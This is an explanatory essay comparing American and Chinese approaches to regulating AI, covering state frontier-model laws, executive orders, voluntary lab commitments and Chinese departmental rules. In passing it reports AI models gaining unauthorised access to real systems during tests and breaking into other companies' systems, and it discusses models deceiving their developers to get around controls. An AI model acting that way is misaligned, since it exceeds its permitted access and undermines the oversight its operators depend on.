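# Is American AI unregulated? Voluntary lab safety programmes, China's mandatory rules, and what each side makes of the other

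## How the United States and China make rules for AI

The United States and China lead the world in AI research, investment and deployment, and their companies build most of the strongest AI systems. Both governments accept that these systems carry risks and need some form of public control. Chinese regulators have issued a series of binding rules for particular kinds of AI service. The American federal government has relied on older laws and promises from companies, while individual states have passed AI laws of their own. Some Chinese experts conclude from this that the United States has practically no AI regulation, which many American specialists think is plainly wrong. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from what each side counts as a rule, and from a Chinese word whose meanings English divides between two words.

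### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, legislators usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compares nine sets of rules and proposals, the frontier laws of California and New York start at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's heaviest duties start at a tenth of that. Computation is only a proxy for danger, however. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large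 ones it covered.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI. It can come from misuse, as when someone uses a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or from loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Current frontier AI bills in American state legislatures set the threshold at more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. This excludes most of what people complain about in AI, such as fabricated news stories and biased hiring tools, which can still do real harm.

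### The kinds of rule and who can enforce them

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that the courts and the agencies named in it can enforce. China's Cybersecurity Law is a statute. Its latest revision added clauses on AI, as the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng points out in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), a Legal Daily interview about China's plans for AI legislation.

Legislatures rarely write detailed rules. They give an agency power over a field, and the agency issues regulations. These bind companies much as a statute does, but the agency can change them without going back to the legislature. Chinese lawyers call a regulation issued by a national agency a departmental rule. One example is the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what appears in a news or video feed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services,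 issued it and enforces it with three other bodies.

A technical standard specifies in finer detail how to test a system, what to record and what to disclose. One Chinese standard, TC260-003, includes requirements for disclosing certain information about a model (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Nobody can punish a company merely for ignoring a voluntary standard, but the standard gains force when a regulator uses it to judge whether a company has met a binding requirement, or when a customer writes it into a contract.

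American presidents can set AI policy by executive order. *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Sehgal, 2026), a briefing from the lawyers of Vermont's legislature, describes an executive order as a unilateral order that may direct executive agencies on how to carry out policy. It is not a statute, and the next president can revoke it without Congress. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to strengthen federal computer systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with industry on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The president can hold officials to such an order, but it applies to a private company only where a statute already gives an agency power over that company.

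Each of the fifty states can also legislate. North Dakota, for example, has made it an offence to stalk or harass someone with an AI-powered robot (Cato Institute, *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*). State officials and courts enforce state laws, but Congress can override them by passing a federal law that takes their place, which is called preemption.

Voluntary commitments are promises that no law obliged a company to make. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to assess their models for severe risks and to publish how they would deal with them. One of the companies, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. No public authority can enforce such a promise merely because a company made it. Unless a legislature turns the promise into law, the pressure to keep it comes from the company's need to protect its reputation with customers, staff and governments.

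### The American pattern

Congress has never passed a general AI statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, fewer than 30 of which had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were provisions inside spending or defence bills, and none of them gave an agency broad power over AI development or use.

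Congress is still considering AI legislation, and dozens of AI bills were in the two chambers in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft has not become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain.

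Because no statute sets federal AI policy, it has changed with the presidency. President Biden's 2023 executive order treated the risks of powerful models as a matter for government and called for testing before deployment. President Trump revoked it. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Siddiqui and colleagues nonetheless find continuity between administrations in the export controls that keep advanced chips from China, in work on international standards, and in a limited willingness to talk to Beijing.

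The administration has since moved partway back toward oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but according to CSIS, the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Someone watching from abroad would have seen a president's AI safety order issued, revoked within fifteen months, and later replaced by one that asks companies to cooperate. That observer could reasonably conclude that the rules had gone away, though this overlooks the American law that is not made by the president.

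The states are the busiest American rule-makers on AI, having introduced hundreds of bills in a few years. Many are as narrow as Oregon's law barring AI agents from using the title of registered nurse, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier models. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. According to CSIS, the most demanding frontier bills failed, and the ones that became law largely match what the labs were already doing. Voluntary commitments and mandatory rules are therefore less distinct in America than the labels imply, since what a lab promises now may later be written into law.

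Laws that predate AI also apply to it. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the letter, and a medical device that contains AI still falls under medical device law. According to the Congressional Research Service, much of the federal effort so far has consisted of agencies working out how far their existing powers extend. Opponents of new legislation argue that these powers are enough. Their argument is strongest where AI has entered a field that already has a regulator, such as medicine or banking. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a particular use, because no sector regulator is responsible for such models.

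### The Chinese pattern

China has no comprehensive AI law either. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing one, and three years later it was still doing so. Its legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. Under the national legislature's plan, published the same day in May, the relevant bodies are only to research and draft legislation, and the legislature will schedule a review as circumstances allow. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, again promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the promise, the country still had no unified national AI statute. Three days later the legislature's standing committee closed a session at which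 it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law among them, only the ratification of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Neither country has a general AI statute, but they differ in what they use instead. Zhi describes the Chinese system as a set of layers. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law apply to everyone, including AI companies. The next layer consists of statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The most specific layer consists of departmental rules for recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the official term for deepfakes and similar synthetic media) and generative AI.

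*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), a Carnegie Endowment study, calls this approach vertical and iterative. It is vertical because each regulation targets one family of applications, whereas the EU's AI Act tries to cover them all. It is iterative because regulators issue a new rule when they find an existing one inadequate. They finished the deep synthesis regulation five days before ChatGPT came out, decided almost at once that it was not enough, and had a draft on generative AI ready by the following April. They also reuse tools from earlier regulations, such as an online registry where companies submit information about how they train and deploy an algorithm. The registry began with the first regulation and was kept in the next two.

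Chinese scholars defend writing narrow rules first and a general law later. Zhi argues that AI is used in such different industries that a single law written too early would be too general, and that court cases and local experiments will show what a national law should contain. Cities and provinces are already running some of those experiments. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the Chinese newsweekly 瞭望, presents local AI laws as a way of finding the path to national ones. But Zhi also wants the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment moved from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority. Those departmental rules are the binding core of Chinese AI regulation, and they have about the same legal rank as American agency regulations. The main difference is that Chinese agencies have used rules of this rank to regulate AI services and American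 agencies mostly have not.

The CAC, which exists to control what circulates online, led the drafting of all three regulations, and this has shaped their content. Sheehan finds that information control is a central goal of each, though not the only one. The algorithm regulation, for example, also protects delivery workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm and bars excessive price discrimination. Sheehan also complains that Western commentators often dismiss these rules because the Communist Party can disregard them whenever it likes. The Party does have that power, but companies still have to build their products around the requirements.

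Standards supply much of the remaining detail, and China promotes them at home and abroad. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the market regulator's own count of 78, of which 49 concern particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Specialists who write in English now distinguish between the two. CSIS, for example, uses "AI safety" for managing risks that stem from powerful models, and "security" for physical and digital protection against malicious use. Translators from Chinese therefore have to choose one. Sheehan calls the document that companies must complete for the algorithm registry a "security self-assessment", but notes that "safety" would work equally well.

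China's registry covers algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and its deep synthesis regulation requires content to "adhere to the correct political direction". These rules mainly address content safety, which means keeping a system from producing or spreading material that the authorities forbid, from fake news to political dissent. Content safety is different from catastrophic risk, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a chatbot that deflects every question about Party history might still coach a user through growing a pathogen. The two concerns overlap in some cases, such as refusing to explain bomb-making.

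Translating *anquan* as "safety" can give Chinese and American officials a wrong idea of what the other side does, even when everyone speaks accurately. Suppose a Chinese official tells American counterparts that public chatbots in China must undergo an *anquan* assessment before launch. The interpreter says "safety assessment", and the Americans imagine scientists testing whether a model will help with bioweapons, though the official mainly meant content and data. The Americans reply that their labs also do extensive safety testing. The interpreter translates this as *anquan* testing, and the official may well wonder how it can count for much if no authority checks what the model tells the public.

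Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", which can hide a change that English speakers consider important. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but both names translate into the same words in Chinese. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with the labs. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider federal shift from safety towards security.

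Chinese officials are familiar with the idea of catastrophic risk. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledges that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, although they finished that work before the Biden order was revoked. It can be hard to tell which risk a given text means. Siddiqui and colleagues quote a Party resolution that promises oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese noun is *anquan*, and the phrase alone doesn't make clear whether the oversight is meant for what a model says or for what it might help someone do.

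## The view that the United States has no AI regulation

Chinese and American AI specialists meet regularly in unofficial discussions known as Track II talks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 of them with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to the centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Some Chinese participants in such talks argue that "the U.S. basically has no AI regulation", in the words of the Geopolitechs newsletter post *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026). The post's writer has taken part in Track II exchanges and described an earlier version of the argument in 2024.

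### The case as its holders put it

In May 2024, just after the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva, Geopolitechs reported that some Chinese experts thought China had already surpassed the United States in AI regulation. Chinese companies had long been required to watermark AI-generated content, use legally obtained training data and carry out safety evaluations. In the experts' view, the United States had no AI law from Congress, had an executive order that might not survive the coming election, and relied on companies' promises. Geopolitechs concluded that Chinese officials and companies had "little confidence in the US's regulatory intent and capability".

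Some Americans shared this worry about the executive order. In *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) warned that without congressional support the administration's AI policies might be unenforceable and even temporary. President Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office, so the Chinese sceptics of 2024 were right about it.

By 2026 some Chinese experts were using the comparison to challenge the United States. The Geopolitechs writer found that many believed China had built a fairly comprehensive system involving many agencies and every layer of the industry, while the United States lacked even a basic federal framework. Some asked why Washington keeps presenting itself as the leader of the conversation on AI safety. Others argued that if Americans are truly worried about frontier AI, they should strengthen their governance at home before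 racing ahead.

A country can know a lot about a danger without having passed a law against it, so the question about leadership is fairly easy to answer. American labs build most of the strongest models, and their researchers are likely to run into new risks before anyone else. It is harder to explain why the United States has not governed itself first. In September 2026 the heads of American technology companies were asking for rules, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

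American politicians usually answer that regulation could make the country lose its lead. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen Qingrui (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for guardrails but insisted that the United States must not lose its edge over China. A Chinese sceptic can reply that if competition with China is a reason not to regulate, Washington must think the race matters more than the danger. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, comes close to this view in the same article, telling the paper that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention and that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside".

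Some Chinese observers also believe that the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. On this view, American talk of AI safety is another way of holding China back. The record only partly fits this theory. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (2026) that the Biden administration pushed hard for safety talks with Beijing while it was imposing export controls. The Chinese government, unhappy about the controls, was at first reluctant to talk.

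There is little evidence of how many people hold this view. Both Geopolitechs accounts come from one writer, who attributes opinions to "some" or "many" experts and names none of them. But the writer attended such discussions and also presents the American position sympathetically, which makes it less likely that the Chinese one is a caricature. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, another regular participant, writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that many experts in both countries share similar concerns about where AI is heading, and that their talks have covered loss of control and biological risks. Xiao doesn't mention a quarrel over American law. No one seems to have published a survey of what Chinese officials or AI experts believe about American AI law.

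### Four different claims

The claim that the United States has no AI regulation could mean that Congress has passed no general AI statute, that no rules apply to AI at all, that American labs do no safety work, or that nobody can enforce what the labs promise. Some of these could be true while others are false. A country might have no general AI statute but many other rules that cover AI, or it might have conscientious labs whose promises nobody could enforce.

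Chinese writers commonly say that the United States has no general AI statute, and they are right. In *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu about why AI doom causes an uproar in America but little in China, Chen Yuli (2026) notes that most of the AI bills in Congress have stalled in committee. China Youth Daily, a state newspaper, said in September 2026 that the United States had not yet formed a unified national scheme for governing AI. But China has no general AI statute either, so the lack of one does not distinguish the two countries.

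The claim that there is no regulation at all is much harder to find in print under a Chinese scholar's name. In *2026全球AI立法大变局*, the law professors Liu Zhong and Li Weimin (2026) describe nearly the opposite problem, a mass of state rules that are fragmented and inconsistent. They count more than 20 American states with AI laws, 150 state AI measures that took effect in 2025, and over 1,500 more bills before state legislatures in 2026. Two years earlier, in *人工智能监管政策与措施的国际比较及启示*, Wang Kaile, Chen Yunwei and Xiong Yonglan (2024) placed the United States alongside the European Union and Britain at the international forefront of AI regulation, and drew on all three for advice to China. All three scholars hold posts at a Chinese Academy of Sciences library in Chengdu, and one also has a post at the academy's university, so this was hardly a fringe opinion. But they were writing before Trump revoked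 the Biden order.

Ordinary Chinese readers who saw only the headlines could come away believing that the United States has no AI regulation. On 17 September 2026 the news site Phoenix ran a summary of a Reuters explainer under a headline about why American law cannot deal with AI that deceives users and even breaks into computer systems. The summary itself describes several laws that do apply, including securities rules and California's law on frontier developers. It also identifies a serious gap in American law, which is that a lab that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has yet been harmed.

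The most careful Chinese argument is that nobody can enforce the labs' promises. An article in Huxiu points out that companies can follow their voluntary commitments selectively. The risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, sets no minimum requirements for companies. The Federal Trade Commission can take a company to court for deceiving consumers, but only after the fact. The article adds that a company's signature on a pledge does not prove that it has disclosed all its accidents, that outsiders could reproduce its tests, or that its safety team has the power to stop a launch. It criticises China nearly as strongly for having plenty of rules but little means of verifying what companies do in practice.

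Xiao makes a related argument in *美国AI治理缘何陷入分歧* (2026), a Chinese-language Global Times commentary on why Americans disagree about governing AI. Xiao writes that boards at the leading American companies decide how openly to release models, and safety teams set red lines for dangerous capabilities. Xiao asks who authorised them to make these decisions and who will hold them accountable. Even a strict American statute would not fully resolve this complaint, because people in Beijing or Nairobi and their governments would still have no say over a release decision in San Francisco. Xiao therefore wants broader international coordination as well as independent audits.

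The remaining claim, that American labs do no safety work, is the least documented, and none of these authors makes it. Xiao assumes that the labs have safety teams and objects to the power those teams hold. Chen Qingrui's article in the Global Times criticises Washington, but it also reports that Anthropic had identified four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It adds that OpenAI had judged one of its own models to have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities under its safety framework. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) mentions security evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos model. Chinese readers can learn a fair amount about American safety testing from their own press and universities.

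Xin's warning that safety may be "pushed aside" is about priorities in Washington. The "little confidence" expressed in 2024 was in the American government's will and ability to regulate. Someone could hold both views and still think the labs work hard on safety. An American who hears a Chinese colleague ask why the United States claims to lead on AI safety may well think the colleague is denying that the labs do anything, when the colleague only meant that leadership should include binding rules.

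### Observers in other countries

A Taipei Times column (2024) made the same comparison as the Chinese experts. It called the absence of federal action in the United States "stark" beside China's rules on generative AI, and suggested that American regulators could learn from those rules. It also warned that part of China's safety assessment is meant to keep a model's output in line with socialist values. *AI Global Trends* (2026), by the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research, classifies the European approach as a "value-centric regulatory framework" and the American one as "market-driven innovation". A reader who saw only these labels could easily assume that the United States leaves AI to the market instead of regulating it.

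Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, complains of a "China-shaped hole" in the American debate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a plan to slow AI development that began with evaluators inside the labs, then moved to coordination among democracies, and finally included China. Carr objects that China already has an extensive system of AI rules, filing and government oversight. This objection concerns what Americans overlook in China and doesn't depend on the United States having no rules. The headline, however, contrasts American calls for rules with Chinese rules that already exist. The Independent, a Ugandan magazine, reprinted the article in October 2026.

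The contrast has also helped China diplomatically. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, describes an American "void of conscience" that China was happy to fill, but the report mentions that California, Illinois and New York require top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks. The leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended the conference, but they may have come for investment or China's goodwill, so their presence shows little about what they think of American law.

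The one large survey on a related question is Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), which covers adults in 25 countries. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports 28,333 respondents outside the United States, interviewed between January and April 2025. The survey did not include China. The figures below are medians across the countries surveyed.

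| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Respondents trusted their own governments (55%) slightly more than the EU. Trust in the EU also extended beyond its member countries, with a median of 48% in those outside it. Pew measured trust, not knowledge of the law. People might distrust the United States on AI because they think it has no rules or bad ones, or because they dislike its president. China's result suggests that having many binding rules does not by itself win trust abroad.

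### From a missing statute to missing safety work

Hardly anyone would conclude directly from "Congress has passed no AI law" that "American labs do nothing about safety". Someone who works within the Chinese system could more easily reach that conclusion through small steps that each seem reasonable. The steps here are only a plausible explanation, because nobody has measured whether Chinese experts reason this way.

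In China, an AI company's safety duties normally come from a regulator. Sheehan, speaking on ChinaTalk, calls China and the United States a "funny inverse" of each other. Chinese labs face so many legal obligations that they add little voluntary testing for frontier risks, while American labs, which have historically faced few, put a lot of energy into such testing.

An expert used to the Chinese system who wanted to know what American labs do about safety would probably look first for a national law. The United States has no general AI statute at that level, but it does have state laws, and anyone who searches only in Washington will miss them and conclude too soon that there are no rules. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) argues that debates about the AI race often overlook how each country divides power between central and local government.

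Without a rule, the labs seem to have no duty to do safety work, since a company can rewrite its own promises. It is then natural to doubt that they do much of it, because safety testing costs money and can delay a release, and the labs are racing each other. Americans reason the same way about other industries. Most would not expect airlines in a country with no aviation regulator to spend generously on maintenance.

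The double meaning of *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security", can reinforce the view that the United States has no AI regulation, because an official who thinks of safety mainly as control over content may not count tests for dangerous capabilities as safety work.

Sceptics who reason this way overlook state laws and other rules that apply without a federal AI statute, and they wrongly assume that companies do safety work only when a law requires it. Labs also do it to protect their reputation, to reduce the risk of lawsuits and because their own staff believe in it. But the sceptics are right that voluntary work is less secure, since a company can cut it back at will.

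Another possible explanation is that the view serves as a debating point. According to the 2024 Geopolitechs account, American experts kept questioning whether China took the most extreme risks of advanced AI seriously and would hold itself to the same standards as the United States. A Chinese participant had a good reply in the lack of an American statute, however much they knew about the labs. Better information about American testing should weaken the view if it rests on a misunderstanding, but will make little difference to a debating point as long as Congress passes nothing. Chinese state media already report on American safety tests, which suggests that the view is in good part a debating point, at least among specialists.

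### What American officials did to encourage the view

American officials gave Chinese experts reason to think that Washington had lost interest in AI safety. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Gewirtz says on ChinaTalk that Vance and other senior officials "openly mocked" the idea of AI safety and promised to concentrate on winning. Gewirtz served in the previous administration and is not neutral, but it is hard to dispute his account that the two governments held no official talks on AI safety in 2025 because the American side did not want them. Andrey Kortunov, a Russian foreign policy analyst writing a month after the summit, took its outcome as a sign that the rest of the West would not necessarily follow Washington on AI.

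The revocation of Biden's executive order had already removed the federal measure that foreigners could most easily point to. Some American analysts were also uneasy. In March 2025, the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* praised the flexibility of decentralised American governance but warned that federal safety rules might be inadequate. By November, Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, was describing the administration as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI" and expected China's influence in international organisations to grow as a result.

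The administration then moved against state AI laws with its order of December 2025. *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that besides challenging these laws in court, the administration considered using federal funding as leverage to persuade states not to enforce them. Seen from Beijing, the federal government was declining to regulate AI and also trying to stop the states from doing so. Yet the order is also evidence against the claim that the United States has no AI regulation, because it targeted existing state laws.

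In 2026 US policy became harder to interpret. KEDM (2026), an American public radio station, reported in July that the administration had started vetting cutting-edge models for cybersecurity risks. Gao's article describes a U-turn from laissez-faire to advance review, but also explains how limited it was. A draft order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release, but Trump cancelled the signing ceremony. The version he signed in June cut this to 30 days and expressly ruled out any compulsory licence.

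In September, the news reaching China again suggested that the United States was moving away from regulating AI. Phoenix, summarising a Wired report, said the White House had dropped a plan for a new AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Technology executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, had telephoned Trump in August to object. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and wise president, and called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported these remarks at length to its Chinese readers. It also reported that Trump had said the same day that the American government already has strong criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies, which fits badly with the idea that the industry is unregulated.

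## The reply that American AI is already regulated

American experts in Track II talks answer that a country can regulate AI without a federal AI statute. They point to state laws written for frontier models and to older federal laws that apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. They add that a federal body tests the strongest American models before release, and that the labs run their own safety programmes. The talks are private, so outsiders cannot know how carefully any one participant words these claims. But most of the laws and agreements behind the claims are public, and they support some claims much better than others.

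### State laws for frontier models

California has the only frontier AI law already in force. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026.

The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A university or a young start-up is therefore exempt from most of them, however capable its model is.

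A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what level of capability it treats as dangerous, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Labs often use a model internally before releasing it, so large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

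Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The California definition probably does not cover a model that breaks into another company's systems, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did in 2026, if it injures nobody and does not deceive its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed these break-ins, but another company might have kept quiet without breaking this law.

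SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to managers with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

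Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon followed it. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment as a substantial overhaul that brought the law close to California's. Like SB 53, the amended act places the heaviest duties on large developers. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it covers a San Francisco lab's models if New Yorkers use them. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours,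 compared with California's usual 15 days.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers there must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. No other state requires this. In California and New York, officials who want to know whether a lab follows its framework depend heavily on what the lab and its employees tell them.

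The state attorney general enforces each of these laws.

| Law | Start | Highest civil penalty | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Protection for whistleblowers on safety teams |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly independent audit |

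The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Wilson Sonsini lists the duty to have a safety framework among the Illinois provisions that take effect later, along with the audits. An American expert who cites "state law" on frontier models in December 2026 is therefore citing one law in force and two that are about to take effect.

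Opponents of state regulation complain that companies face a patchwork of conflicting laws, and Levi and colleagues also use the word "patchwork". The complaint has some merit for AI in general, because states have introduced hundreds of bills on everything from hiring to nursing. It is weaker for frontier models, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's SB 53. A lab that already complies with SB 53 will have to meet an extra deadline in New York and pay for an auditor in Illinois, which should be manageable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

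### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

Before 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading its customers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes the breach itself unlawful. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from those that don't comply. New York requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk, and Illinois imposes a nearly identical duty.

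Suppose a lab promises in its framework not to release a model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards work. The lab's own tests show that a new model has this ability and that the safeguards fail, but the lab releases it anyway because a competitor is about to launch. California's attorney general would only have to show that the lab broke its promise, not that the model is dangerous, which experts could dispute for years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

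This answers much of the Chinese argument that nobody can enforce what the labs promise, but not all of it, because each lab still writes its own promise. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the lab decide how much risk is too much. A lab can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promised very little could therefore comply fully while releasing a dangerous model. The law might also tempt a cautious lab to promise less than it intends to do, because the lab can be held only to what it writes down.

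The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the California law classes as large. Several violations could cost more, and a public lawsuit would embarrass a lab that markets itself as responsible. But a lab that expected to earn billions from an early release would not change its plans because of the fine alone.

The frontier laws largely match what the labs were already doing, so their main effect is on a lab that later wants to stop. A lab that could have quietly dropped its testing under a purely voluntary scheme now has to announce the change or break the law.

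### Consumer protection and criminal law

The main federal consumer protection law that applies to AI companies is the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" regardless of the product, so it covers chatbots. In 2024 the commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

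The commission could use the same power against a lab that falsely claimed to have run safety tests. But deception requires a misleading claim, so a lab that openly sold a model with no safeguards would not be deceiving anyone. The commission would have to argue that the sale was unfair because it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury. That argument would be hard to make about a possible biological attack on people who had never used the product, because the law is about how businesses treat their customers. The commission also cannot usually fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It normally obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company later violates it.

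Criminal law has a similar limit. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It names three existing statutes, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. These laws are severe, but they target the person who carries out an attack. A lab whose model helped the attacker has not necessarily committed a crime, and the statutes do not require it to test the model first.

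### The export controls on Fable 5

The federal government came much closer to stopping a model in June 2026, using a law that Congress had not written for chatbots. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

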